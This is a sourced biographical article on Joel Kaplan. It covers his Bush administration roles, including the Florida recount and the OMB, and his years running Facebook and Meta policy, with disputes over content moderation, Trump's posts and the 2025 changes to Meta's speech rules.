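# Joel Kaplan: career from the Bush White House to Meta's Chief Global Affairs Officer

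## Harvard, the Marines, the Supreme Court and the Bush White House, 1991–2011

Joel Kaplan is an American lawyer and former White House aide who runs policy and communications worldwide for Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He has been Chief Global Affairs Officer since January 2025. He will leave in 2027, as Allen reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (2026).

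Before Facebook hired him in 2011, Kaplan spent eight years in the administration of President George W. Bush. Government records date his jobs there almost to the day but contain much less about what he did in them. The main source for that is a journalist who talked to his former colleagues many years later.

### Education, military service and a change of party

Kaplan grew up in suburban Boston and earned a bachelor's degree in government from Harvard in 1991. He was an active Democrat in college. According to Edelman's *Bush Adviser Was Dem Delegate*, an April 2006 article in Harvard's student newspaper, he belonged to the Harvard Democrats and served as a delegate in the party's 1990 state convention process. He also campaigned for the university to assign students to its residential houses at random.

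He then became an artillery officer in the Marine Corps. Accounts differ on how long he stayed. The official biographies, from the White House's *Joel D. Kaplan* to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*, have four years. JTA, a Jewish news agency that profiled him in May 2006, has three. The journalist Benjamin Wofford, who wrote a long profile of Kaplan for the magazine WIRED, put it at two when Hendrix (2022), in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World*, interviewed him. Kaplan's own answer, to a senator who asked him in 2003, was "Just under 4 years", and the calendar is on his side. He finished college in 1991 and law school in 1998, and a law degree takes three years, which leaves a gap of about four. (The White House biography puts the Marines after his whole education, which doesn't fit those dates.)

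After Harvard Law School, Kaplan clerked for Judge J. Michael Luttig of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit and then for Justice Antonin Scalia of the Supreme Court. A clerk is a young lawyer who spends about a year researching cases and drafting opinions for one judge. Each justice normally takes only four a year, so the job distinguishes a lawyer for the rest of a career. Scalia was the best-known advocate of reading the Constitution according to its original meaning, and later employers took a year in his chambers as a sign that a lawyer was both very able and acceptable to the conservative movement. Luttig had once clerked for Scalia, and nearly all of Luttig's own clerks went on to clerk at the Supreme Court, most of them for Scalia or Clarence Thomas. People who came up this way hired and recommended each other for decades, for judgeships and for jobs in the Justice Department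 and Republican White Houses.

Kaplan switched his registration from Democrat to Republican in the late 1990s, after law school, Wofford told Hendrix. Wofford traces the start of this shift to the campus protests against the Gulf War in Kaplan's last year of college. He switched before any Republican had given him a political job. In the summer of 2000, right after clerking for Scalia, he joined the Bush campaign in Austin as a policy adviser.

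### The Florida recount

That November the presidency depended on a few hundred votes in Florida. The state's supreme court had allowed counties to continue recounting by hand until Sunday, November 26. On the Wednesday before, Miami-Dade County's three-member canvassing board, which ran the county's count, concluded that it could not recount all 654,000 ballots by the deadline. It decided to examine only the about 10,750 ballots on which the machines had found no vote for president. To do this, it moved from a conference room on the eighteenth floor of a government building to a smaller office one floor up, near the machines, where outsiders could see far less.

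Republicans were furious, and a crowd chanted, sat down in the hallway and pounded on doors. Many of the protesters were not locals. Time's *Mob Scene In Miami*, a report from that week, said that one top congressional aide had posed as a tourist. A Democratic observer alleged that protesters had punched and kicked him, and the county's Democratic chairman alleged that about two dozen had pushed him. Republicans disputed this. About two hours after the police restored order, the board voted 3 to 0 to stop counting. The event became known as the Brooks Brothers riot, after the clothing company, because the protesters wore business clothes.

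Kaplan's name does not appear in that report. He gave his own account at a Senate hearing in July 2003, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Nomination of Joel D. Kaplan* (2004). He testified that he had been there as an official observer for the Bush campaign, and that before he went into the counting room he had seen people protesting but nothing that looked violent. He said he was "not, to my recollection, a participant" and was not in charge of the people outside. Frank Lautenberg, the New Jersey Democrat who questioned him hardest, accepted that he had been in the counting room. But Kaplan had told committee staff that he knew several of the protesters, and Lautenberg wanted to know why he had not put his head out of the door and asked them to calm down.

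Some later reports go further than Kaplan's sworn account. Talking Points Memo's 2006 blog post *New WH Policy Chief Was “Brooks Brothers” Rioter* said he took part in the riot and coined its name, but cited no witness who saw him in the crowd. The sworn account should carry more weight because lying would have been a crime and his hostile questioner did not contest it. It is unclear who coined the name. Lautenberg thought Kaplan did, and JTA attributed a slightly different phrase to him, "Brooks Brothers Uprising".

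The more serious charge is that Kaplan failed to act. Wofford, drawing on a book that the reporter Jake Tapper wrote soon after the election, told Hendrix that David Leahy, the county's election supervisor, pleaded with the Bush observers to go out and speak to the crowd. By this account, Kaplan and a colleague stalled, then said they would do it only if the board moved the count back downstairs. If that is right, Kaplan used the disturbance as leverage, which he did not make clear in his Senate testimony. Wofford also suggested that history might have gone differently if Kaplan had gone out and quieted the protesters.

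That last step is much weaker than the rest. It assumes that the crowd would have listened to a campaign lawyer of about thirty, when by Wofford's own account a Republican congressman was leading it, and that the board would have continued counting. Leahy denied the second assumption in the Los Angeles Times' *Miami-Dade Election Official Denies Being Intimidated* (2000), describing "a noisy, peaceful protest" and saying the board stopped for lack of time. At his best guess of 60 ballots an hour, inspecting 10,750 ballots would have taken about 180 hours, and the deadline was only about four days away. But Democracy Now! (2000) reported that Leahy had told the New York Times that he had weighed the protests in the decision. He could have considered the protests without being intimidated by them, but the two statements together leave their effect on the board uncertain.

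The recount would also have had to find enough votes for Gore. He had gained 157 in the first 135 of the county's 614 precincts, which made a large gain look likely, but those precincts leaned heavily Democratic. In early 2001 the Miami Herald had accountants examine the county's disputed ballots and estimated that Gore would probably have gained no more than 49 votes from them. Bush's final margin in the state was 537. The evidence supports the claim that Kaplan declined to help calm a protest that suited his side, but not that he decided the election.

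### Special assistant and budget official, 2001–2006

Kaplan entered the White House in January 2001 as a special assistant to the president in the office of the chief of staff. His job was to get departments to agree on a proposal when a policy involved several of them. According to the White House, his subjects included international economic affairs, homeland security, energy and transportation. He got to know the officials who ran the departments, and he worked under Joshua Bolten, then the deputy chief of staff for policy, whom he would follow through two more jobs.

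Bolten took over the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2003, and Bush nominated Kaplan as Bolten's deputy. OMB is small but influences nearly everything the executive branch does. As Kaplan described the budget cycle at his hearing, agencies submit their spending requests, typically in September, and OMB reviews them and returns them with changes, a step called the "passback". The result becomes the budget that the president proposes to Congress. Once Congress has passed the spending bills, OMB oversees how agencies carry them out. It also reviews agencies' draft regulations before they can take effect, so it can delay or change rules that Congress does not vote on.

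Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired Kaplan's confirmation hearing, complained that the Agriculture Department had moved more than $150 million out of four conservation programs that Congress had funded, as she understood it, on OMB's instructions. Kaplan pledged to try to prevent such transfers without permission. Senator Lautenberg doubted that a 33-year-old with two clerkships and two and a half years in the White House was ready for the number two job at OMB. Kaplan answered that he had sat in on budget reviews at every stage, and that as a Marine he had led a platoon of 45 and been second in command of a battery of 150.

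Kaplan's hearing took place on July 29, and the Senate confirmed him as deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget two days later by voice vote, according to the timeline from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs (2003). The Office of Management and Budget's *Senate Unanimously Confirms Joel David Kaplan as Deputy Director of OMB* (2003) describes the vote as unanimous, but the Senate does not record how each senator votes in a voice vote.

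One thing he said in this job is easy to check. In January 2006, as the administration was forecasting a deficit of more than $400 billion for the year, Kaplan said that it would cut the deficit in half by 2009. Bush had made that promise two years earlier, and the White House measured it from the $521 billion it had then forecast for 2004. The target was therefore about $260 billion. The actual deficits, by fiscal year (which ends in September), were these:

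| Fiscal year | Federal deficit, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 413 |
| 2005 | 318 |
| 2006 | 248 |
| 2007 | 161 |
| 2008 | 459 |
| 2009 | 1,413 |

The administration met its target of halving the forecast 2004 deficit three years early, but in 2009, the target year, the deficit exceeded that target by more than a trillion dollars. The financial crisis explains most of the miss, because tax revenue collapsed and the government spent heavily on rescuing banks. Before Bush left office, the Congressional Budget Office was already projecting a 2009 deficit of about $1.2 trillion. It would be unfair to blame Kaplan personally for this. The early success was also partly due to a generous baseline, since the actual 2004 deficit was more than $100 billion below the forecast.

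A similar forecast he made in 2003 had been more accurate. He told the senators that by 2006 the deficit would be half its projected 2003 level as a share of the economy. OMB had projected a 2003 deficit of about 4.2 percent of gross domestic product, and the 2006 deficit was just under 2 percent.

### Deputy chief of staff for policy, 2006–2009

In April 2006 Bolten became White House chief of staff and brought Kaplan with him. PBS News Hour (2006) called Kaplan Bolten's "right-hand man". Kaplan took over day-to-day policy from Karl Rove, Bush's closest political adviser, who kept his title but turned to the coming congressional elections.

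The White House's *Personnel Announcement* (2006) made Kaplan, as deputy chief of staff for policy, responsible for the "policy development process", working with the cabinet agencies and four policy councils, the White House bodies that coordinate departments on subjects such as the economy and national security. The deputy chief has no legal power to decide anything, but in practice has a large say in which disputes reach the president, which options are presented, and who takes part in the discussion. A cabinet secretary who wants something the White House staff dislikes has to get past the deputy chief. This influence can be very large, though few records link it to a named person.

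Official biographies agree with one another and are reliable on posts and dates, but at this point they no longer show how much influence Kaplan had. *Mr. Joel Kaplan*, a U.S. Naval Academy speaker's biography from his Facebook years, says he "framed strategic decisions on a full range of policy matters", which could mean that he settled policy disputes or only organized the discussions. In his conversation with Hendrix, Wofford gave three more specific examples of Kaplan's work, drawn from interviews with people who had worked with him. Each can be partly checked against the public record of what Congress and the agencies did.

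Immigration came first, in 2007, when Bush backed a bill that combined tighter border enforcement with a path to legal status for about 12 million people living in the country illegally. Wofford writes that the White House sent Kaplan to Congress to negotiate, and that Republicans then turned on their own president. Republicans did turn on him. On June 28, 2007, a motion to move the bill to a final vote got 46 votes in the Senate when it needed 60, and only 12 of the 49 Republicans supported it. Wofford also claims that Democrats were overwhelmingly in favor, but this overstates their support, because 15 of them voted no. Two cabinet secretaries, Michael Chertoff and Carlos Gutierrez, were the public faces of the negotiation, while Kaplan worked in the background, and the size of his role is unclear.

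The surveillance law went better. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get a warrant from a special court before spying on certain communications inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush authorized some interception without warrants, which newspapers revealed in 2005. Wofford said Kaplan went to congressional Democrats and struck a compromise on rewriting the law. The version that Bush signed in July 2008 let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and it shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their past cooperation. Democrats obtained court review of the surveillance procedures and a warrant requirement for targeting Americans overseas. The bill passed the House by 293 votes to 129 and the Senate by 69 to 28, with a large minority of Democrats in favor in each chamber. The terms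 and the votes suggest a real compromise, but they don't confirm who negotiated it.

A former White House colleague told Wofford that these two episodes taught Kaplan that Democrats could be reasoned with and that losing Republicans' support was dangerous. Wofford thinks Kaplan carried this lesson to Facebook. That is plausible, but it explains his later career so conveniently that it calls for some caution. The account comes from one unnamed colleague, and Wofford reported it in 2022, when Kaplan's handling of Republicans at Facebook was already notorious. Wofford also put the surveillance deal before the immigration failure, although the final votes came in the opposite order. Kaplan may well have drawn the lesson anyway, but the neat sequence probably comes from the retelling.

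In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, which obliged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether they endangered the public, or to give a reason grounded in the law for not deciding. The EPA's head, Stephen Johnson, wanted to regulate them and to make climate change part of Bush's legacy, but Kaplan, according to Wofford, "intervened and said no". The outcome is consistent with that account. In July 2008 the agency published a long document asking for public comment and left the decision to the next administration. Of Wofford's three cases, this one would show the most personal power, because a White House aide would have overruled the head of an agency on a matter that the law assigns to the agency. It also has the weakest evidence, a single remark in an interview. Bush had opposed mandatory limits on carbon dioxide since 2001,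 so Kaplan may have been enforcing the president's view more than his own.

Kaplan made a rare public appearance during the rescue of the carmakers. Interaksyon's *Meta taps Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) carries a Reuters photograph of him taking a question about aid to the industry at a White House briefing on December 10, 2008, though the photograph establishes only that he spoke for the administration. General Motors and Chrysler were close to running out of cash, and the White House had agreed with Democratic leaders on a bill to lend them about $14 billion. The House passed it that night, but it failed the next day in the Senate, where most Republicans opposed it. On December 19 Bush lent the companies money from the bank rescue fund instead. The failed bill would have given Kaplan another example of a deal with Democrats that his own party blocked, and a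 better one than anything in the surveillance fight.

Kaplan stayed until the administration ended in January 2009 and was one of the few aides who served all eight years. His colleagues included Brett Kavanaugh, the future Supreme Court justice and, according to Fortune (2018), a longtime friend.

### Energy Future Holdings

Kaplan next worked for Energy Future Holdings, a large Texas electricity company. Private investors had bought it in 2007 for about $45 billion, most of it borrowed, in what was then the largest deal of its kind. As executive vice president for public policy and external affairs, he oversaw public affairs for the whole business, according to the U.S. Naval Academy. The company's power plants burned a lot of coal, so the federal climate rules he had reportedly helped hold off in Washington now threatened to raise his employer's costs. The biographies give his title and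 duties but little else, so it is hard to say what he achieved there. It was his first job representing a company to the government, and he held it for about two years before Facebook recruited him for its Washington office in 2011.

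## Running Facebook's policy work, 2011–2024: what insiders, documents and the company say

Facebook announced on May 26, 2011, that Kaplan would become its vice president of US public policy, a new post overseeing dealings with federal and state officials. The company had more than 500 million users, and Congress and the Obama administration were pressing it about privacy and security. Republicans had just taken control of the House, while both of Facebook's registered lobbyists were Democrats, according to the Associated Press (2011). The same day, Facebook also announced that it had hired a second former Bush aide, Myriah Jordan, to lobby Congress.

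Kaplan's link to the company was Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer and a Democrat who had worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury Department. They met on their first night at Harvard in 1987, dated briefly and stayed friends, Wofford told Hendrix. When Bush's staff arrived in Washington, she gave them a welcome brunch, where some Clinton aides refused to talk to Kaplan because of the Florida recount. Ten years later she wanted someone to help lead Facebook's small Washington office. Their friendship probably explains why she thought of him, but Facebook had good reason to want a senior Republican anyway.

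Facebook had a small policy team in Washington before Kaplan joined in 2011, so Allen slightly overstated the case when he broke the news of Kaplan's departure in 2026 and wrote that Kaplan had built the US team "from scratch". The company had one employee in Washington in 2007, three at the end of 2009 and 12 with Kaplan and Jordan, according to Roll Call's *Facebook Extends Lobbying Reach Into GOP Circles* (2011). It already used outside lobbying firms from both parties, and in the first quarter of 2011 it spent $230,000 on federal lobbying, more than five times as much as a year earlier. A year before Kaplan came, it had also hired Marne Levine from the White House to run global policy from Washington, according to Nextgov's *Facebook taps White House official for VP post* (2010). Still, most of the growth happened under Kaplan. Facebook's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $1.4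 million in 2011 to nearly $20 million in 2020.

The early work, such as teaching members of Congress to use Facebook, was mostly about image. Kaplan's standing grew after Edward Snowden leaked documents on government surveillance in 2013. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, went to the Oval Office to see Obama about it, he took Kaplan rather than Sandberg or Levine. In October 2014 Levine left to become chief operating officer of Instagram, and Kaplan took over her job as head of global policy but stayed in Washington, according to The Hill's *Facebook lobbyist chief promoted to global policy head*.

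### Lobbyists and rule-writers under one executive

Kaplan now oversaw both the staff who lobbied governments and the staff who wrote content policy, the rules on what users may post. When a politician's post seemed to break a rule, the same executive was responsible for the rule and for staying on good terms with the politician. Someone suggested Wofford imagine an oil company where the people who set regional gas prices and the people who lobby Congress had the same boss.

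Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer until 2018, called this a core problem. He wrote in 2020 that a single organization handled "both the rules of the platform and keeping governments happy". He thought people could hardly apply abstract principles while the company also judged them on whether they kept politicians from regulating it. He wanted different vice presidents to represent the two interests. Samidh Chakrabarti led the civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political abuse. He also wanted the functions separated, according to Wofford.

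Stamos's criticism appears in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a leaked internal memo that a departing employee wrote in December 2020. Facebook labeled publishers "repeat offenders" after its outside fact-checkers rated several of their posts false. In early 2020, the employee wrote, public policy staff challenged a number of these labels, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU, and Facebook withdrew many of them. One challenge described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and ready to complain publicly about bias. Most names are blacked out in the leaked copy, so it is unclear how many of these cases Kaplan handled himself. A colleague who commented on the memo noted that Twitter had put the two functions in separate reporting lines.

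Another colleague objected that the real danger was growing censorship, and that the author wanted both less interference from executives and a more opinionated company. The author quoted Facebook's official explanation that policy staff contributed translation, political context and knowledge of regulatory risks. Guy Rosen, the vice president for safety and security, defended their involvement to the Wall Street Journal in December 2018, in an article that Fox News republished in part. He said employees were still adjusting to having policy staff involved "every step of the way". A spokeswoman added that products for everyone required a wide variety of perspectives.

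These are good reasons to consult the lobbyists, but they don't explain why one executive should supervise both them and the people who write the rules. The memo suggested that public policy staff could manage relationships with politicians and explain decisions to them without taking part in the decisions.

### Trump's 2015 video and the newsworthiness exemption

In December 2015 Donald Trump, then seeking the Republican nomination, posted a video calling for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. Employees protested that it was hate speech, and senior leaders and policy experts inside the company agreed, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This* (2020), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, drafted a paper with four options. Facebook could remove the video, make a one-time exception, exempt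 political speech broadly, or weaken the rules for everyone. (A spokesman later said that nobody had seriously considered the last.)

Kaplan joined an emergency meeting by video call from India. Wofford said Kaplan was the first to argue for leaving the post alone, because Trump was a candidate in good standing and Republicans would treat its removal as censorship. The New York Times had earlier reported his advice as "Don't poke the bear". The video disgusted Zuckerberg and he wanted it gone, but Kaplan and others talked him out of it. The executives settled on an unwritten allowance for newsworthy political speech, which they applied case by case.

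Bickert gave the Post a different reason. She said executives had understood Trump to be advocating an immigration policy, not speaking about all Muslims. She also said she did not remember the paper with the four options.

The company announced a formal exemption in October 2016. In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) promised to allow more newsworthy posts "even if they might otherwise violate our standards", without mentioning Trump. The spokesman said the company adopted the policy because reviewers had made the embarrassing mistake of removing the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. But on the day of the announcement, Fortune (2016) relayed a report that Zuckerberg had overruled employees who wanted to delete Trump's posts, and that some reviewers had threatened to quit. The photograph and the dispute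 over Trump's posts probably both led to the policy. The announcement is largely about images and nudity, which fits the photograph, but by then executives had been making allowances for political speech for ten months.

In 2015, Kaplan helped create Facebook's first exception for politicians, which was narrower than the one that followed in September 2019. That month Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had joined in 2018 as head of global affairs, announced that fact-checkers would not review politicians' claims and that most content rules would not apply to them. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*, a 2025 Post article reprinted by the Irish News, merges the two decisions and says Zuckerberg exempted politicians from most of the rules in 2015.

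### False news and Russia after the 2016 election

People at Facebook told Wofford that Kaplan's power grew almost immediately when Trump won. He had supported Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio in the primaries, but the company now needed someone who could talk to a Republican White House and Congress.

In December 2016 Facebook's security engineers presented Project P, an investigation of how false news had spread during the campaign, and pointed to dozens of pages that had published it. Kaplan and other leaders in Washington opposed closing the pages immediately, because this would hit conservatives hardest. NDTV reported that the company closed far fewer pages than the engineers had proposed while it worked on a policy. That same month, according to The Irish News, Kaplan went to Trump Tower to interview for the job of budget director. Nothing shows that the interview affected his advice, but the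 overlap is uncomfortable, and the company's structure made it worse.

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Kaplan had also argued against naming Russia in a paper on foreign influence that the security team published in April 2017. He worried that Republicans would accuse Facebook of siding with Democrats, and Sandberg supported him. Facebook replied that the paper had cited a US intelligence report on Russia and that the government was better placed to say who was responsible.

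Later in 2017, Facebook planned to show more posts from friends and family in its news feed and fewer from publishers. Kaplan asked whether right-leaning publishers would lose more than others. The data showed that they would, partly because they posted more material that broke the rules, and he won changes he considered more evenhanded.

### Common Ground and "Eat Your Veggies"

This argument about uneven effects came up repeatedly in the fight over polarization. In 2017 and 2018, a task force called Common Ground tried to make political opponents less hostile to each other on Facebook, without trying to change their beliefs. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, reconstructed its work from internal documents and interviews. The team proposed, for example, letting moderators move an argument about vaccines between two members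 of a parenting group into a temporary subgroup. It also wanted to recommend a wider range of groups to users. Its staff warned that such changes might reduce engagement, meaning time spent, likes, comments and shares, and called some of them "antigrowth".

Separate integrity teams, which worked on spam, clickbait and false news, had found that a small pool of hyperactive, very partisan users caused a disproportionate share of these problems. In the United States, the teams also found more accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left. Measures that treated everyone alike, such as showing less clickbait, therefore reduced conservative content more than liberal content.

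All significant proposals to change ranking for integrity reasons had to pass review by engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees called the process "Eat Your Veggies", and Wofford said Kaplan ran it and questioned engineers like a skilled prosecutor. Kaplan called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", according to people who heard him. Negative reviews from his team ended a plan to classify extremely partisan content, and the process stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

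The best-documented case is a proposal called Sparing Sharing. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over Facebook's ranking than someone who did so with 15. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the news feed integrity team, wanted to reduce the spread of content that these hyperactive users favored. The change would have affected both the far right and the far left, and his data scientists thought it would also help against spam and Russian-style manipulation. People who were there said Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that became super-sharers to sell cookies. Kaplan told the reporters he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting, told them to make the change but cut its weight by 80 percent, and asked them not to bring him something like that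 again.

Conservatives at Facebook told Wofford that the engineers were naive. They said that with Republicans controlling Congress and the White House, changes to the algorithm would have political consequences, intended or not. Lindsey Shepard, a former product marketing director who helped set up the reviews, also thought it reasonable to worry that overzealous engineers would let their politics influence the platform. She said that when reviewers could not agree, they took the dispute to Zuckerberg. Kaplan said he had approved some changes and, with the others, had been trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process.

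The conservatives were right that the consequences would be political, but probably wrong to see Common Ground as a left-wing project. Several of its members had studied under Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who often criticizes the left, and one progressive employee complained to Wofford that it would have favored moderates over radicals on her own side too. The deeper disagreement was about fairness. Uribe's team thought a rule was fair if it applied to everyone's behavior in the same way, while Kaplan wanted to know whether it would affect left and right to a similar degree. If one side breaks the rules more often, no effective rule can pass Kaplan's test. After he left, Uribe also objected that his proposals hurt conservatives more in the United States but that the opposite was true in other countries.

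Facebook shelved Common Ground in late summer 2018. According to the Fox News article, one reason was fear of conservative complaints, which Kaplan raised. But the proposals also threatened to reduce engagement, and the company was on the defensive after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users. Chris Cox, the chief product officer and the project's main supporter, had lost most of his fights over it and left the company some months later. Kaplan's opposition mattered, but the project might well have failed without it.

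### The Indian case in 2019

During India's 2019 election, Facebook's automated tools were flagging networks that spread political spam. More of these networks supported Narendra Modi's governing BJP than supported its rivals. Wofford told Hendrix that the matter reached Kaplan, who also went to India and answered questions from a parliamentary committee. A few days before voting began, Facebook stopped enforcing its rules against "civic spam" and against domestic networks that hide their coordination. The change applied worldwide, and Facebook did not tell the public. Wofford believed that one suspension lasted three months and the other six.

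Facebook used the time to find out why the tools flagged more right-leaning accounts. A test on American data produced the same pattern, flagging publishers such as the Daily Wire and Sinclair. When enforcement resumed that fall, Facebook had raised its standard for acting against domestic networks and now required a record of serious offenses such as incitement or terrorism. People familiar with the meetings attributed the new standard to Kaplan and Rosen, and one said the aim was a rule that would be "ultra defensible" if Congress or the press asked questions.

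Wofford's remark that there were "no cops on the beat" for six months is overstated. In July 2019 Facebook announced that it had removed a domestic network in Honduras, some of it run by people who managed the government's social media. The suspension may have covered only the automated tools. Wofford did not say who ordered it, so the evidence ties Kaplan more closely to the higher bar than to the suspension.

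Katie Harbath, who had worked closely with Kaplan on elections, linked this decision to the attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters on January 6, 2021. The "Stop the Steal" networks, which spread the false claim that Trump had won the 2020 election, were coordinated but had no record of serious offenses. Facebook's own researchers later gave this as one reason the company had struggled to act against them. A lower threshold might have let Facebook act earlier, but it's hard to say how much difference that would have made.

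### Trump's posts in 2020

In May 2020, Trump falsely claimed on Facebook that Michigan's secretary of state had illegally sent absentee ballots to voters. Employees asked Kaplan to remove the post under Facebook's rules against voter suppression. He answered that users should be free to call election rules illegal, even if they were wrong, because someone might later challenge those rules in court, according to people and internal correspondence cited in The Irish News. Facebook left the post up.

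Later that month, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump wrote that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Policy staff again urged removal, and Kaplan and other leaders argued for keeping the post in the name of free expression. Facebook's Washington executives thought the post came close to breaking the rules but didn't, because the rules let leaders warn the public about the use of force. NDTV reported that they also urgently asked the White House to reword or delete it. Trump and Zuckerberg then spoke by phone. According to Wofford, Zuckerberg had first called the White House and pleaded for the conversation, which Kaplan arranged and listened to in silence. Trump posted again to say he had meant a warning, and Zuckerberg cited this when he publicly explained why Facebook would leave the original post up.

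This is the clearest example of the conflict Stamos described. The office that judged whether the post broke the rules was also asking its author to change it to make it easier to defend. More than 5,000 employees denounced the outcome. In late June Zuckerberg said Facebook would start labeling newsworthy posts that broke its rules, though the company added that Trump's post would not have qualified.

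### The Kavanaugh hearing and the Wynn-Williams allegations

Kaplan's personal conduct caused protests too. On September 27, 2018, he sat behind his friend Brett Kavanaugh at the Senate hearing on Christine Blasey Ford's allegation that Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her when both were in high school, which Kavanaugh denied. Facebook said Kaplan attended in a personal capacity (Laursen, 2018, *Facebook's Policy Chief Was Sitting Behind Brett Kavanaugh at His Senate Hearing*), but many employees thought its head of global policy could not appear at such a hearing as a private person. According to The Irish News, Kaplan told a companywide meeting that he was supporting a longtime friend, and he did not apologize. But The New York Times reported that October that he had written "I want to apologize" in a note to staff. He may have been sorry for surprising his colleagues but not for going.

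In her memoir *Careless People*, published in March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director who worked under Kaplan, alleges that he made repeated sexual remarks to her and subjected her to unwanted sexual contact at a company party. She also writes that he pressed her to work during maternity leave despite severe complications from childbirth, and that Facebook fired her in 2017 in retaliation for reporting him. Meta says that an internal investigation at the time cleared Kaplan and found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded, and that it fired her over her performance. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. The order did not settle whether her allegations were true. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, mainly about Facebook and China. In May, Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican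 chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked Meta how it had handled her complaint.

### Advice, decisions and leaks

Most of what is known about Kaplan's advice comes from anonymous sources, many of whom had lost arguments to him. Leaks are also selective. The departing employee wrote his memo to argue for separating the two teams, and he chose cases that supported his argument. No public list exists of all the proposals that went through "Eat Your Veggies", so outsiders can't tell whether Kaplan's team blocked most of them or only a few memorable ones. Kaplan has said very little in public about these disputes.

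Even so, the central claim is well supported. Many people told reporters at different newspapers that he warned, year after year, against measures that would fall more heavily on conservatives, and his own replies are compatible with that. Semafor described him in 2025 as one of Meta's most forceful internal opponents of restrictions on political speech. One possible explanation is Wofford's theory that he learned in the White House to fear losing Republicans. Another is that he sincerely believes in free expression.

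It is harder to establish how much difference Kaplan made. On the largest questions he advised Zuckerberg, who made the decision. People who knew both men told Wofford that the two thought very much alike, so it is difficult to tell whether Kaplan persuaded Zuckerberg or told him what he already believed. The 2015 video is the best evidence of persuasion, because Zuckerberg initially disagreed with him. Kaplan had more direct power in the reviews, where his department's disapproval could end a project before Zuckerberg had to decide.

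Kaplan's influence on what users saw is even harder to establish. Wofford cited a New York University study of the months around the 2020 election, in which far-right sources drew more interaction than all others and lost none for spreading misinformation. But interaction depends on what people like as well as on what Facebook shows them. On the evening of January 6, Zuckerberg consulted Sandberg, Kaplan and Clegg on a call, according to Fortune (2022), and the company then suspended Trump's account. Kaplan's advice that night is not publicly known.

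## Promotion in January 2025, the change in Meta's speech rules and the planned departure

On January 2, 2025, less than three weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that Kaplan would succeed Nick Clegg, to whom he had reported. Kevin Martin, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who had also worked for Bush's campaign, took Kaplan's old post as vice president for global policy. Clegg's job had grown in 2022, when he took over much of Sheryl Sandberg's role, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* (2025). As Chief Global Affairs Officer, Kaplan ran communications as well as policy. He also led Meta's dealings with the new administration, and within a week he announced new rules on what users could say. Alex Stamos had objected in 2020 to combining responsibility for government relations and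 speech rules.

### Repairing relations with Trump

Most reporters saw the appointment as part of an effort to make peace with Trump. Meta had good reason to try, because it had suspended his account after January 6 and restored it only in 2023, and during the 2024 campaign he called Facebook "an enemy of the people" and threatened to imprison Zuckerberg. After Trump won, Zuckerberg dined with him at Mar-a-Lago and Meta gave $1 million to his inaugural fund, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta taps Republican Joel Kaplan to head global affairs*. In December Kaplan joined Trump and JD Vance at the New York Stock Exchange, Quartz reported. Days after the promotion, Zuckerberg added to Meta's board Dana White, a close friend of Trump who runs the fighting company UFC.

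In explaining the promotion, Clegg praised the skill and integrity of Kaplan, his deputy, and Zuckerberg cited Kaplan's "deep experience and insight leading our policy work". Fortune (2025) wrote that Zuckerberg had "sacked" Clegg, but both men publicly described a friendly handover.

Kaplan had run global policy for ten years and was the obvious internal candidate under either explanation, so choosing him reveals little about Zuckerberg's motives. The timing and the other gestures are better evidence, and they support the political explanation.

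### "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes"

Kaplan set out the new speech rules in a post on January 7. The first change was that Meta would stop using outside organizations to fact-check posts in the United States. Facebook had paid these organizations to rate posts since December 2016. It put warnings on posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. Kaplan argued that experts have biases like everyone else, that these had influenced what the fact-checkers chose to check, and that too much legitimate political debate had been given warnings. Zuckerberg was harsher, calling the fact-checkers "too politically biased".

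Community Notes would replace the third-party fact-checkers. Users who sign up as contributors write notes adding context to a post, and other contributors rate the notes. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's staff don't write the notes or choose which ones appear, and a note does not reduce a post's reach.

Kaplan also removed restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender identity. He thought people should be able to say on Facebook what they could say on television or in Congress. The revised policy on hateful conduct allowed users, for example, to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.

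Until then, automated systems had searched for every kind of violation. Kaplan narrowed them to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would generally wait until a user reported the post. He did this because Meta had been removing millions of posts a day, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg admitted in his video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, that the tradeoff was that Meta would catch "less bad stuff".

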